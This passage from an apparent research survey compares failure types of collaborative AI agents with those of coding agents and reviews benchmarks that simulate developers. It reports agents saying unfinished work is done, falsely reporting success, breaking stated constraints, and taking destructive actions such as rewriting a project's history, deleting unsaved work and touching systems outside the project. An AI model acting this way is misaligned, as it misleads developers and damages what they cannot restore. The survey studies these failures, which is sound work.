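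Shao also drew on *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, by Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) of the AI company Answer.AI. Of the 20 tasks they describe, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. They couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

According to Shao, the failures fell into four of the five categories: communication, situational awareness, planning and environment awareness. Shao skipped personalisation because the Answer.AI cases contained no personal information, so they don't show whether personalisation failures also occur in software engineering.

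Several of the Answer.AI cases clearly fit a failure category. The team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway doesn't have, which is a failure of environment awareness. It also got stuck endlessly trying to extract papers from Google Scholar pages, which looks like poor planning. In another case, it ignored a request to build an example with a particular web framework until after some back-and-forth with the user.

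Other cases fit Collaborative Gym's list of failures less well. In one, the code integrating two applications was so bad that the user found it more confusing than writing it from scratch would have been. The list has no failure type for bad code because it was written to describe how agents work with people.

Two users are too few to show how common these failures are. Even if both had met all four kinds of failure, the true share of users who do so could be as low as 22%, since 0.22² is about 0.05. They also worked in the same group, on the same project, with the same product. Shao was also applying categories from Shao's own study, and these are so broad that most problems in joint work would fit one of them. A stronger test would have people with no connection to the study sort the failures independently, with "none of these" as an option. Still, one well-documented case, such as the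 Railway case, is enough to show that a kind of failure can occur in software work.

Devin has also changed. Cognition reports in its *Devin Annual Performance Review 2025* (2025) that Devin migrated each of a bank's files in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for human engineers. Cognition chose which successes to report, and they involve repetitive work that Devin is given instructions for beforehand. Such work leaves the agent less to ask about than most of Answer.AI's tasks did.

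### Matching the categories to developers' complaints

The table uses studies of developers to make a broader comparison. It matches Collaborative Gym's five categories with failures that Tang and colleagues found in logs and failures that the Answer.AI team described. The last row covers failures outside those categories.

| Collaborative Gym category | What developers met | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
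| Communication | Agents guessed at incomplete requests and reported unfinished work as done | Clear | The agent fails to ask for, or accurately give, information the work depends on |
| Situational awareness | Agents broke constraints that developers had already stated | Clear | The agent loses or disregards earlier messages |
| Planning | Agents acted before reading enough of the project, and Devin got stuck in a loop | Partial | Tang and colleagues treat hasty action as a cause of failures and have no separate planning category |
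| Environment awareness | Devin attempted an impossible deployment, and another agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for it | Clear | The agent misjudges what its tools allow |
| Personalisation | Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to | Partial | The evidence covers stated preferences, since Tang and colleagues excluded broader ones |
| None | Agents wrote faulty code or blamed the wrong part of a project | Absent | The list covers joint work, not errors in the product |

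Agents communicate poorly in both Collaborative Gym and software engineering, but the problems differ. With real users in Collaborative Gym, the most common communication failure was that the agent gave no progress updates or didn't say that it had finished. Shao and colleagues point out that displaying the agent's actions would reduce some of this silence, and coding tools already display them. Developers can instead get too much information. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) describes coding agents that stream raw actions faster than a developer can follow, without enough explanation. One developer observed by Kumar and colleagues overlooked a link in a long reply and searched the web for it. More frequent messages might therefore help someone planning a trip but annoy a developer.

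*Challenges and Paths* also reports that the most often reported challenge in human-agent collaboration is recognising when to involve a person. However, the paper cites Shao's earlier work for this claim, and Shao's post presents the paper as a more formal discussion of the same ideas, so the claim is not independent evidence that the same failures appear in software engineering.

The frequencies are even harder to compare. Tang and colleagues report shares of all breakdowns, while Shao and colleagues report shares of sessions. A rough conversion is possible, because Tang and colleagues also give the chance that a session contains a breakdown: 51.9% if the previous session in the same project had one, and 33.6% if it didn't. If the overall share p stays steady from session to session, then

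p = 0.519p + 0.336(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 41%. In Collaborative Gym, 65% of real sessions had a communication failure alone. But this doesn't mean that coding agents fail less often. Shao and colleagues marked the failures they saw whether or not the user complained, whereas Tang and colleagues counted only those that drew pushback. The agents were different too.

### Where the missing information is

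In a simulated travel task, the budget exists only in the user's hidden information, so the agent has to ask for it. By contrast, a developer's tacit knowledge, the kind people gain from experience and seldom write down, is partly visible in the code. *Challenges and Paths* gives an example from astropy, an astronomy library. Someone opened an issue asking for a way to load data in a new file format. Developers who add a format normally write code for both reading and saving it, but the issue didn't include this, and the models tested on it added only reading.

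An agent might have learned this convention by looking at how the project handles other formats. The failure to ask questions in travel planning may therefore appear in software as a failure to examine the project. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of wrong diagnoses to agents acting before they had gathered enough information about the project.

An agent still has to ask about some requirements. In another example from *Challenges and Paths*, an agent building an academic's website can assume that the site needs a list of publications, but should ask whether to include the person's grade average. Wang, Yang and colleagues contrast such work with booking a hotel, where the agent mainly has to fill in a fixed set of options. A designer can write those options into a simulated user's prompt fairly easily, but it is much harder to write down everything an experienced developer expects of a large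 codebase.

Developers can also be wrong about their own problem. Someone at Answer.AI asked Devin why a login feature wasn't working on a server that a script had set up. The script wasn't the cause, but Devin never suggested looking elsewhere. Hidden information in a simulated travel task is correct by design, so an agent will do well there if it always believes the user. In software engineering, the same agent could waste hours of a developer's time by looking for the fault in the wrong place.

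### Longer sessions and lasting effects

Shao and colleagues stopped agents after 30 actions in the simulated sessions, while the coding sessions in the first release of *SWE-chat* averaged about 59 tool calls. A shorter session gives an agent fewer opportunities to drop an instruction. If an agent hypothetically had a 1% chance of dropping an instruction at each action, its chance of doing so at least once would be 26% over 30 actions and 45% over 59. Real agents won't have a constant rate.

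Some of this difference comes from a minority of very long sessions. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the median command-line session had five messages from the developer, and the longest 5% had about 59 or more.

Work on a project also continues after a session ends. Wang, Yang and colleagues ask whether an agent told to use the project's logging system instead of print statements will still do so the following week. Unrelated travel tasks can't test this. Breakdowns tend to follow one another, which suggests that problems persist in software projects, although the reason may just be that some projects are harder than others.

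Coding agents' mistakes can also have lasting effects. An unwanted paragraph in a shared travel plan is easy to delete, and no simulated traveller in Collaborative Gym could lose money on a flight. In the logs, coding agents put the wrong page on a live website, rewrote a project's saved history, and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to that history. Among breakdowns that damaged something, 7.8% of those on the command line affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.6% of those in code editors.

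The harm from an agent's mistake depends on whether the action can be undone. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, while a traveller may be unable to cancel a non-refundable ticket, so a coding mistake isn't always worse than a travel mistake. A simulation that counts unconfirmed actions without recording which ones can be undone is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do.

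Real developers seem to take the risk into account. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers stopped the agent early in 61% of cases when its response included commands and in 21% when it didn't. They also stopped it more often when it took many actions, so commands may not be the only reason. A simulated developer that sees only the agent's messages would have no reason to intervene at the same moments.

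### Tests, editing and expertise

Software gives agents feedback that a travel plan can't. When an agent runs a malformed command, it usually gets an error message straight away. Among malformed commands with a visible resolution, agents corrected about 20% without pushback, compared with 3% for breakdowns in general. (Tang and colleagues word the 20% as a share of all malformed commands, but that would be more self-corrections than they found in the whole dataset.)

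Tests can catch faulty code in the same way, but they are an independent check only if the agent didn't write them. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the developer must also check that the tests reflect what the developer wanted. An agent that misunderstands a request can write code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. Tests should therefore reduce some kinds of failure much more than others, so the mix of failures found in travel planning is less likely to carry over to software engineering.

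Users can also fix things themselves, in software engineering as in other work. In Collaborative Gym, the share of real users' actions that changed the shared work or used its tools directly ranged from 21% in data analysis to 32% in writing. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers wrote code on 14 issues, and on 10 of those they only edited what the agent had suggested.

Working at the same time as the agent seems to be harder in code. One developer edited the code while the agent was running, and the agent duplicated part of the fix. Others waited for it to finish because they were afraid of losing track of the changes. By contrast, in a follow-up experiment in Collaborative Gym, 70% of the travel planners and data analysts preferred being able to act at any time to taking turns with the agent. All of them had tried the turn-taking version first, so practice may have made the second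 version seem better. But the experiment gave no sign of the reluctance that some developers showed.

Expertise affects which failures users notice and how they respond. A developer can often point to the faulty function, while a traveller may say only that a plan feels rushed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers who had contributed more than ten recent changes to a project included expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for other developers. Developers who gave the agent expert knowledge succeeded on 14 of 22 issues, and those who didn't succeeded on 2 of 7. This difference could easily be due to chance, but if expert feedback does help, simulated developers who lack that expertise would make agents look worse than they are with experienced users.

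### Data analysis as the closest of the earlier tasks

Data analysis is the most like software engineering of Collaborative Gym's three tasks. The agent writes and runs code in the shared notebook, and the task's participants had experience with Python and data analysis. Some of the problems also look like those in software engineering. In one session, the agent kept hitting the same errors when it ran code, didn't follow the user's suggestions, and got stuck in a loop. In another, it did better by asking for help when it was unsure about installing a package.

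Data analysis resembles software engineering only up to a point. The analyst starts with a few tables rather than a large body of code written by other people, and wants a finding more than a program that someone will maintain. A notebook used for one analysis also has fewer unstated conventions for an agent to break.

Even in data analysis, it is uncertain whether findings from simulated users apply to real users, because the balance of initiative differed more between the two groups there than in the other two tasks. Shao and colleagues also report failure rates only for all three tasks combined. Separate rates for the data-analysis sessions would let other researchers check whether the failures there resemble coding failures more closely than the travel failures do.

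### Kinds of failure and their frequency

Communication failures are probably general. They can arise whenever the agent needs something that only the user knows, or the user has to rely on the agent's account of its work. They appear with travellers, analysts and developers, and with agents built on different models. A team that finds such a failure in simulated travel planning has good reason to look for it in a coding agent.

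The case against carrying over failure rates is at least as good, because the rates vary widely even within software engineering. Tang and colleagues' seven forms of breakdown rank similarly by frequency in code editors and on the command line, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82, about the same as the 0.803 between simulated and real users in Collaborative Gym. Yet faulty code makes up nearly three times as large a share of breakdowns in editors as on the command line. If two ways of using coding agents can differ this much, there is little reason to expect a failure's rate in simulated travel planning to predict its rate among developers.

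## How coding benchmarks simulate a developer

Failure rates from simulated travellers are a poor guide to coding agents, so several research groups now simulate the developer instead. One approach adds a simulated user to an existing coding benchmark. The benchmark has tests that check the finished code, but its tasks never involved a conversation. The other approach, replay, reruns a recorded session with a new agent and a simulated version of the original developer. The recording contains the real developer's messages, but the developer wrote them in reply to a different agent.

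### Taking information out of the task

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes details from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and lets the agent ask a simulated user for them. It tests separately whether the agent notices that something is missing, asks a useful question, and uses the answer. A low score alone wouldn't show which step failed. Interaction improved performance by up to 74%. With a gain of that size, an agent that solved 20 of 100 tasks without interaction would solve about 35.

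*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) withholds the whole bug report from the agent, which gets only a short opening message that a language model wrote from the report's title. The simulated user has the full report but not the fix or the tests, and it can't run code. Before sending a reply, it checks for mistakes such as claiming to have run the program.

| Tasks solved, out of 500 | Standard agent | Agent told to resolve ambiguity | Agent that lists missing details and asks about them |
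|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

The standard agent rarely asked for information, and an instruction to resolve ambiguity raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 20 points. So the benchmark can detect a failure to ask, and better instructions can fix much of it. Once both models asked questions, the larger GPT-5 had almost no advantage. In one session, GPT-5 asked a long list of questions and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on how to handle invalid input, and guessed wrong.

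To see how much the conversation mattered, King and Flanigan made the user unavailable after the opening message on 50 of the tasks. Success rates fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on the model. But the agents still solved 26% to 44% of these tasks, perhaps because they worked out the problem from the code or had seen the public bug reports in training. An agent can do just as well on such tasks without asking the user any questions.

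People also read 120 of the simulated dialogues and found that in 97.5% of them, the user stayed faithful to the report, pursued its goal and respected its limits throughout. This shows that the simulator follows its instructions, but not that it behaves like a developer, who would know far more than the report contains.

### Requirements one at a time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) takes 75 complicated tasks from three benchmarks and gives the simulated user the full instructions. The user opens with a vague request and comments on the agent's plan. It then reads the code after each revision and adds requirements one at a time. It can search and read files but can't edit them or run tests. It imitates the manner of the most common type of developer in SWE-chat, the "expert nitpicker", who writes short messages and cares about exact details. The final code counts as correct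 if it passes the original benchmark's checks.

The best agents solved about half of the tasks when they had all the instructions from the start, but only about a quarter with the simulated user. The drop could come from the gradual release of requirements or from how the simulated user behaves. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral user, which hands over the requirements when the agent asks.

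| Tasks solved | All instructions at the start | Neutral user | Expert nitpicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two best agents, roughly four-fifths of the fall already occurred with the neutral user. The nitpicker's slower disclosure accounts for only another four to seven points, or three to five tasks out of 75, which could be chance. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from something else in the set-up, possibly that the simulated user drops details when it rephrases the instructions.

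The failure analysis gives this some support. In an audit of 287 unsuccessful sessions, GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of failure. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. About 12% were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which weren't the agent's fault.

The results may also depend on which model plays the user. GPT 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Opus 4.7 was the user, but lost by 24.0% to 30.7% when GPT 5.5 was the user. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but either way, a company couldn't use this benchmark to choose between the two agents.

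Raghavendra and colleagues compare one simulated session with a real one from SWE-chat, on a different task. Both users write briefly and add one thing at a time. But the real developer mostly makes new requests, asking for one database table after another, while the simulated user repeatedly says that part of the work is wrong and then gives the exact names to use. If the agent hadn't already been given those names, this pushback results from the hidden information and is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's work.

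### Developers who are exacting, vague or changeable

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) uses three patterns of behaviour observed in SWE-chat. The expert nitpicker makes precise corrections, the vague requester leaves most decisions to the agent, and the mind changer reverses direction partway through. A second language model checks each message against the role and the task before the agent receives it.

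One of their sessions shows an agent responding badly to doubt. The task was to fix a bug in astropy, the astronomy library, and the agent's first change was the correct one-line fix. The vague requester then asked whether it handled every combination properly. The agent rewrote much of the surrounding code, which broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before, and the simulated user replied that it looked fine.

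In a pilot with only 11 tasks, the agent broke at least one passing test in four or five tasks with each type of user, compared with two when it received the original task description. A difference that small could easily be chance. Brehme and colleagues leave a comparison with real SWE-chat sessions to future work.

Their simulated user, unlike Dialogue-SWEBench's, also sees the reference solution. In the astropy task, the nitpicker told the agent exactly what to write on one line. Few developers who ask for help with a bug already have the fix, and a simulated user that has it can end up debugging for the agent.

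### Replaying a developer's messages

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks. A suitable session needed several messages from the developer, code the researchers could restore to its starting state, and a result they could check on a local machine.

The new agent receives the developer's original opening request. For each task, the simulator has a prompt based on the developer's later messages and the circumstances in which each one makes sense. After every agent turn, the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. In a message, it may ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell the agent to look at something outside the conversation.

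A language model scores the final code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as success. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of seven agents, with 63% success and an average of 1.38 corrections per session, counting a mild hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 was the worst, with 40% success and 2.17 corrections per session. The code from the original sessions passed the same test only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the developer, can't appear in code.

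Across the seven agents, success and corrections had a correlation of −0.92. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. That is very plausible, but a simulator instructed to speak when the agent's progress calls for feedback would produce a similar pattern. The correlation doesn't show whether real developers' corrections would fall by the same amount.

Four annotators then compared real and simulated sessions in pairs, and mistook the simulated one for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 48% to 60%. This is stronger evidence of resemblance than the similar test in Collaborative Gym, though the judgements come from only 52 tasks. But a simulator that borrows a real developer's words should sound like a developer, and it is harder for it to know when those words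 apply.

### What the developer wanted, and when

A scripted objection makes no sense if the new agent never makes the mistake that the original developer objected to. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) replaces the script with a model of what the developer wanted.

The model consists of intents, which are the results or pieces of information the developer sought. Each intent has criteria for accepting the work and may have conditions for when the developer would raise or drop it, such as a failing test or the completion of another intent. Language model agents draft, review and revise this model from the recording. During the replay, a language model judges the agent's latest turn against the criteria and conditions, a program updates the status of each intent, and the language model writes the developer's next message. The simulated developer gives up on an intent after four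 turns without progress on it.

Kim and colleagues describe an agent that committed all staged changes (those marked for the next saved version) without asking the developer which ones to include. The other details here are invented to show how a replay could go when the new agent avoids this mistake.

| | Recorded session | Replay with a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Asks the agent to fix a date bug and commit the fix | Makes the same request |
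| Agent | Fixes the bug and commits everything, including the developer's unfinished settings file | Fixes the bug, lists the staged files and asks which to commit |
| Developer | Objects, and asks for a commit with only the fix | Asks for a commit with only the fix |
| Agent | Undoes the commit and makes a new one | Commits the fix |
| Developer | Asks for a line in the list of changes | Asks for a line in the list of changes |

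In the second request, the developer wants a commit that contains only the fix. When the new agent asks before committing, the developer doesn't have that commit yet but also has no bad commit to object to, so the simulated developer answers the question. Once the agent has made the commit, the condition for the last request is met, and the simulated developer asks for the line in the list of changes. A simulator limited to the recorded messages would object to a commit the agent never made.

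The score for a replay is

score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the percentage of the developer's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated developers sent after the opening request. Both are 2 in the example, so the new agent gets no credit for avoiding the bad commit if it meets the same goals. An agent that guessed correctly which file to commit, without asking, would need only one message and score 50% more. The formula treats an answer to a sensible question as the same burden as a correction, which is a poor way to measure whether an agent asks when it should.

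An example from the paper shows both the value of conditions and how a model of intents can lose information. A developer wanted a command to print its help text in certain cases. A code review suggested adding a hint that explained why the text appeared, and the developer asked for the hint, provided the change was small. The simulated developer also asked for a hint in a replay where the review suggested one, but not in a replay where the review didn't.

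But the real developer had also rejected the original agent's first edit and told it to create a separate branch (an independent line of changes) before doing anything else. The intent model included the need for a branch but not the requirement to create it first. In the first replay, the simulated developer still hadn't mentioned the branch after the agent's third turn.

### Agents told to repeat or avoid a mistake

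Kim and colleagues compared four simulators on 89 recorded sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of SWE-chat. First they gave each simulator a real conversation up to some point and asked it for the developer's next message. A language model then rated how similar the simulated message was to the real one.

In the second test, they replayed each session with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat the actions that the developer had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. If the simulator responds to what the agent does, the version that avoids those actions should score higher. A win rate of 50% would mean that the simulator produced no difference between the two versions.

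| Simulator | Similarity, one reply (0–100) | Similarity, three replies (0–100) | Win rate of the agent that avoided mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the developer's goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |

The SWE-INTERACT simulator is at a disadvantage here because Kim and colleagues didn't let it inspect the code, which it does in its own benchmark.

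Even the best similarity score, 53.2, is modest, equal to an average of about 3.1 on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5. The lead over SWE-Together for single replies comes almost entirely from style, since the two score 49.5 and 49.0 for content. Over three replies, even the plain prompt nearly matches SWE-WhatIf on content (42.2 against 42.7), probably because it states most of the requirements at once, although its replies read nothing like a developer's. Content similarity is therefore weak evidence of whether a simulator raises things at the right time.

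SWE-WhatIf's win rate of 66.3% comes from 52 tasks won, 23 lost and 14 tied. Only its result was significantly above chance, but that doesn't establish that it adapts better than SWE-Together. A rough calculation that treats the two results as independent puts the gap at 11 points, give or take 13. Pairing the results by task could make the estimate more precise, but the paper compares each simulator only with chance.

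The test also uses mistakes that the simulator could already have information about, because its intent model came from the same recording as the instructions to the two agents. A high win rate therefore shows that the simulator can recognise old mistakes, but it might still miss new ones.

The errors are probably the most useful results. For each simulator, a language model labelled 178 replays with every kind of fault that appeared in at least one message.

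| Share of replays | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Passively let the agent continue | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

Each design fails differently. The simulator with the plain prompt gives too much information at the start. SWE-INTERACT's simulator demands things the real developer never wanted, such as another test run, which makes an agent look more burdensome than it is. SWE-Together's simulator follows its script and runs out of things to say, so an agent can make a new kind of mistake without being told. Its 96.1% partly follows from the rule that silence is the default, but the label applies only where the real developer had stepped in or had already stopped.

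SWE-WhatIf has the most even record, but in more than half of its replays the simulated developer still asked for something the real one never requested. When GPT-6 Luna was given pairs of whole sessions, it told SWE-WhatIf's simulated developer from the real one about 75% of the time and SWE-Together's about 98% of the time, although human annotators had barely been able to tell SWE-Together's sessions from real ones. The replays by Kim and colleagues required a reply after every agent turn, so repeated messages telling the agent to carry on may have made the simulator easier to recognise.

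### Which agent looks best

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among five models in replays of 58 tasks. The replay ranking agreed better with Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, than SWE-Together's leaderboard did (Kendall correlations of 0.80 and 0.60). Five models form only ten pairs, so this difference means that the replay ranking matched Agent Arena's order on just one more pair.

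The agents' ranking also depended on how much detail developers gave in their opening request. GPT-6 Sol came first when the request was detailed, and Opus 5.5 when it was brief. This result needs repeating, because the two groups had only 26 and 32 tasks, each run once. If it holds up, a simulator that puts its requirements in the opening request will favour agents like GPT-6 Sol, even when the developers it stands in for don't work that way.

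Kim and colleagues also let 16 people read replays of their own sessions. All 16 used coding agents, but only four were software engineers. Each person predicted how three named agents would rank, read up to three turns with each agent without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. Fourteen people's final rankings differed from their predictions, and ten changed their first choice.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with what chance would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the final rankings were unrelated to the predictions, about 13 of the 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. Either the participants knew very little about how the agents would handle their work, or three turns were too few to judge by. The study didn't check whether the agents they came to prefer served them better afterwards.

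The participants' opinions of the simulated versions of themselves are more informative. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five people found their simulated version too formal or wordy, and three said it kept insisting on things they would have let go.

### Narrower checks on follow-ups and corrections

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) uses replay to test whether written notes on a developer's preferences improve an agent's work. The simulated developer has a summary of everything the real developer asked for in the session. After each agent turn, the simulated developer requests the most important thing still missing or says it has no further requests.

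A language model compared the simulator's follow-ups with the real developer's in 171 replays. The simulated follow-ups covered all the real requirements in 59.65% of replays, some in 29.82%, and none in 10.53%. Because the simulator worked from a summary of the real developer's messages, this mainly shows that it passes on the information it was given.

The denominator is also unclear. Huang, Du and Lan describe the 171 as part of 210 replays, but they also report that the simulated developer followed up in only 52 to 65 of the 210 replays under each of four conditions, so the 171 probably come from all 840 replays. If so, the simulated developer asked for nothing further in more than 70% of replays, and the check can't show how often a real developer would have spoken up in those replays.

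*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for an agent. Its simulated users have profiles of preferences and decide after each response whether it needs correcting. The researchers validated this procedure against the correction histories of real users, but they caution that simulated feedback can't capture how varied and unpredictable people are over a long collaboration.

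### Which failures a simulated developer can reveal

Failure to ask is the easiest failure to test, because the designer knows exactly what information is missing. Dialogue-SWEBench clearly separates agents that ask from those that don't. But it removes text from a bug report, which an agent can recover with one good question. An agent could do well on the benchmark without learning the expert knowledge that developers in the study by Kumar and colleagues often brought up only after seeing the code.

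The evidence on lost requirements is better, because studies with simulated users and studies with real users found the same problem. Forgotten requirements were among the two most common causes of failure in SWE-INTERACT, and breaking an explicit constraint was the most common breakdown in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied. Zhou, Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with preferences taken from one person's real corrections. Agents followed 31.6% of these preferences without a record of the corrections, and only 55.0% when given the full list of rules. Replay is well suited to studying this failure because the recording shows when the developer stated each requirement.

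A simulated developer can also show how an agent responds to a correction, as in the ruined astropy fix. However, the simulated users in SWE-INTERACT, SWE-DIVE and Dialogue-SWEBench know the true requirements, as simulated travellers do. To test whether an agent would politely disagree with a developer who is wrong, a benchmark needs a simulated developer who makes mistakes on purpose.

SWE-WhatIf also misses some failures because it treats anything the recorded developer didn't object to as accepted. If the original developer overlooked a security hole, the simulated one will probably approve it too. If a new agent clutters the code with comments and the recording has no reaction to comments, the simulated developer ignores them. A new agent could therefore annoy developers in new ways without lowering its score.

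In another respect, simulated developers are too observant. SWE-WhatIf's simulator reads every command and its result, while a person may only skim them. An agent that falsely reports success is much less likely to fool the simulator than a person, so replays may make false reports look less harmful than they are.

Replays also limit the simulated developer to conversation. In SWE-Together, it can't interrupt the agent during a turn or edit a file. The developers Kumar and colleagues observed did both, and they were especially likely to stop the agent when it ran commands. A simulated developer that must wait for the turn to end finds out about a harmful command only after it has run.

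Such commands are less likely to come up in the first place, because Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main result depended on deployment, private credentials or a live service. Nobody could safely reproduce those sessions on a local machine. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the sessions in which an agent is most likely to damage something the developer can't restore.

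## How to check a simulator and combine it with human sessions

The replay simulators for coding agents each had different faults, so a researcher choosing one needs a measure that detects them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such measures by deliberately breaking a simulated user and checking whether its score fell.

### Ten planted faults

One study began with real sessions in which people used agents to make things like web apps, games and logos. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user's goal, constraints, writing style and conditions for stopping. A simulated user with this profile then worked with a new agent, once normally and once with a planted fault.

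The researchers scored both versions with evaluation suites adapted from four earlier projects. One was *SimulatorArena*, for which Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 annotated conversations to test whether simulators can reliably stand in for people. The others were SWE-Together, the VISTA simulation toolkit, and the User-Sim Index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues. A suite caught a fault if at least one of its metrics reliably fell. Two people also examined each pair in a sample and tried to identify the faulty replay.

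| What the faulty simulated user does | Existing suites that caught it, out of 4 | People's accuracy (guessing is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | 0 | 53% |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | 3 | 51% |
| Approves broken work | 1 | 66% |
| Stops too early | 1 | 51% |
| States all requirements at the start | 3 | 50% |
| Pursues a different goal | 1 | 57% |
| Forgets the user's constraints | 1 | 53% |
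| Writes in a different style | 2 | 57% |
| Debugs the code for the agent | 3 | 51% |
| Switches language | 2 | 68% |

Among existing suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five and the User-Sim Index caught none. But they missed different faults, so a researcher who used all four would have caught nine.

The new suite that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they devised both the faults and the suite. The rule also favors suites with many metrics. If a suite has eight independent metrics, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has an 18% chance of counting as a caught fault. The User-Sim Index had only one chance to catch each fault. It scored the users with the wrong writing style lower in 91% of samples of 100 sessions, but this still counted as a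 miss.

The result for favouritism was also close. A biased user lowered the new suite's measure of agreement between agent rankings by 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.08) and SimulatorArena's by 0.03 (interval just below 0 to 0.04). In a second test, the new measure scored sets of sound replays higher than fully biased sets 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best existing metric. When only a tenth of the replays were biased, it did so 55% of the time, little better than chance.

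Some existing scores usually ranked the worse user higher. The combined scores of SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together were higher for the sound user than for the one who approved broken work in only 29% to 37% of pairs. This is probably because a user who accepts everything stays on topic and seldom complains.

The new suite had a similar problem with simulated users that stopped too early. The normal simulator talked more than real users do. Stopping early partly offset this by bringing the length of its sessions closer to that of real ones, which raised the behaviour score.

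These scores also can't reliably identify individual bad sessions. Even with the best metric, a researcher who wanted to let through only 5% of the faulty replays (those with a changed goal or style, for example) would have to discard 90% of the sound ones. The scores are more useful for rejecting a whole simulator than for filtering its sessions.

### Agents, populations and individual sessions

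The new suite scores a simulator at three levels, each from 0 to 100. The first is whether it ranks agents correctly. A language model labels the user's reactions, and an agent's score is

(accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected) / all labelled reactions

A user who accepts two things, corrects one, adds a request and then stops gives the agent a score of (2 + 1 − 1) / 5, or 0.4. The researchers rank nine agents this way and compare the result with a reference ranking from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. The formula counts every stop in the agent's favour, even when a user gives up in frustration, so the reference ranking doesn't exactly reflect user satisfaction.

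The second level compares populations on the mix of things users do (reporting a bug, refining a result), their style, how many messages they send, how much more often they complain after an agent's error, and how much of the information comes from them. The third level compares each replay with the original session to check whether the simulated user kept the same goal, constraints and personality.

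Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages. Three of the simulators are their own and use the profiles described above with different language models.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual session | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
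| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to act as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at every level, because a simulator can do well at one level and badly at another. A simulated user who is equally harsh to every agent behaves unlike real people but doesn't change how the agents rank. A simulated population can produce the right share of bug reports even if the wrong users make them. A simulated user can also keep to its goal while holding one agent to a lower standard than another. In one example, a user had asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

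The leads are small. Unless some agents tied, SimulatorArena's simulator correctly ordered 30 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine agents, and the Sonnet 5 simulator correctly ordered 26. The profile-based simulators probably also have an advantage on individual sessions, because they start with a detailed description of the user they are compared with.

All eight researchers list Arena as an affiliation, and two also list the University of California, Los Angeles. Arena publishes rankings of AI models based on people's votes, so it has an interest in how others judge simulated alternatives to those rankings.

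### The user who debugs for the agent

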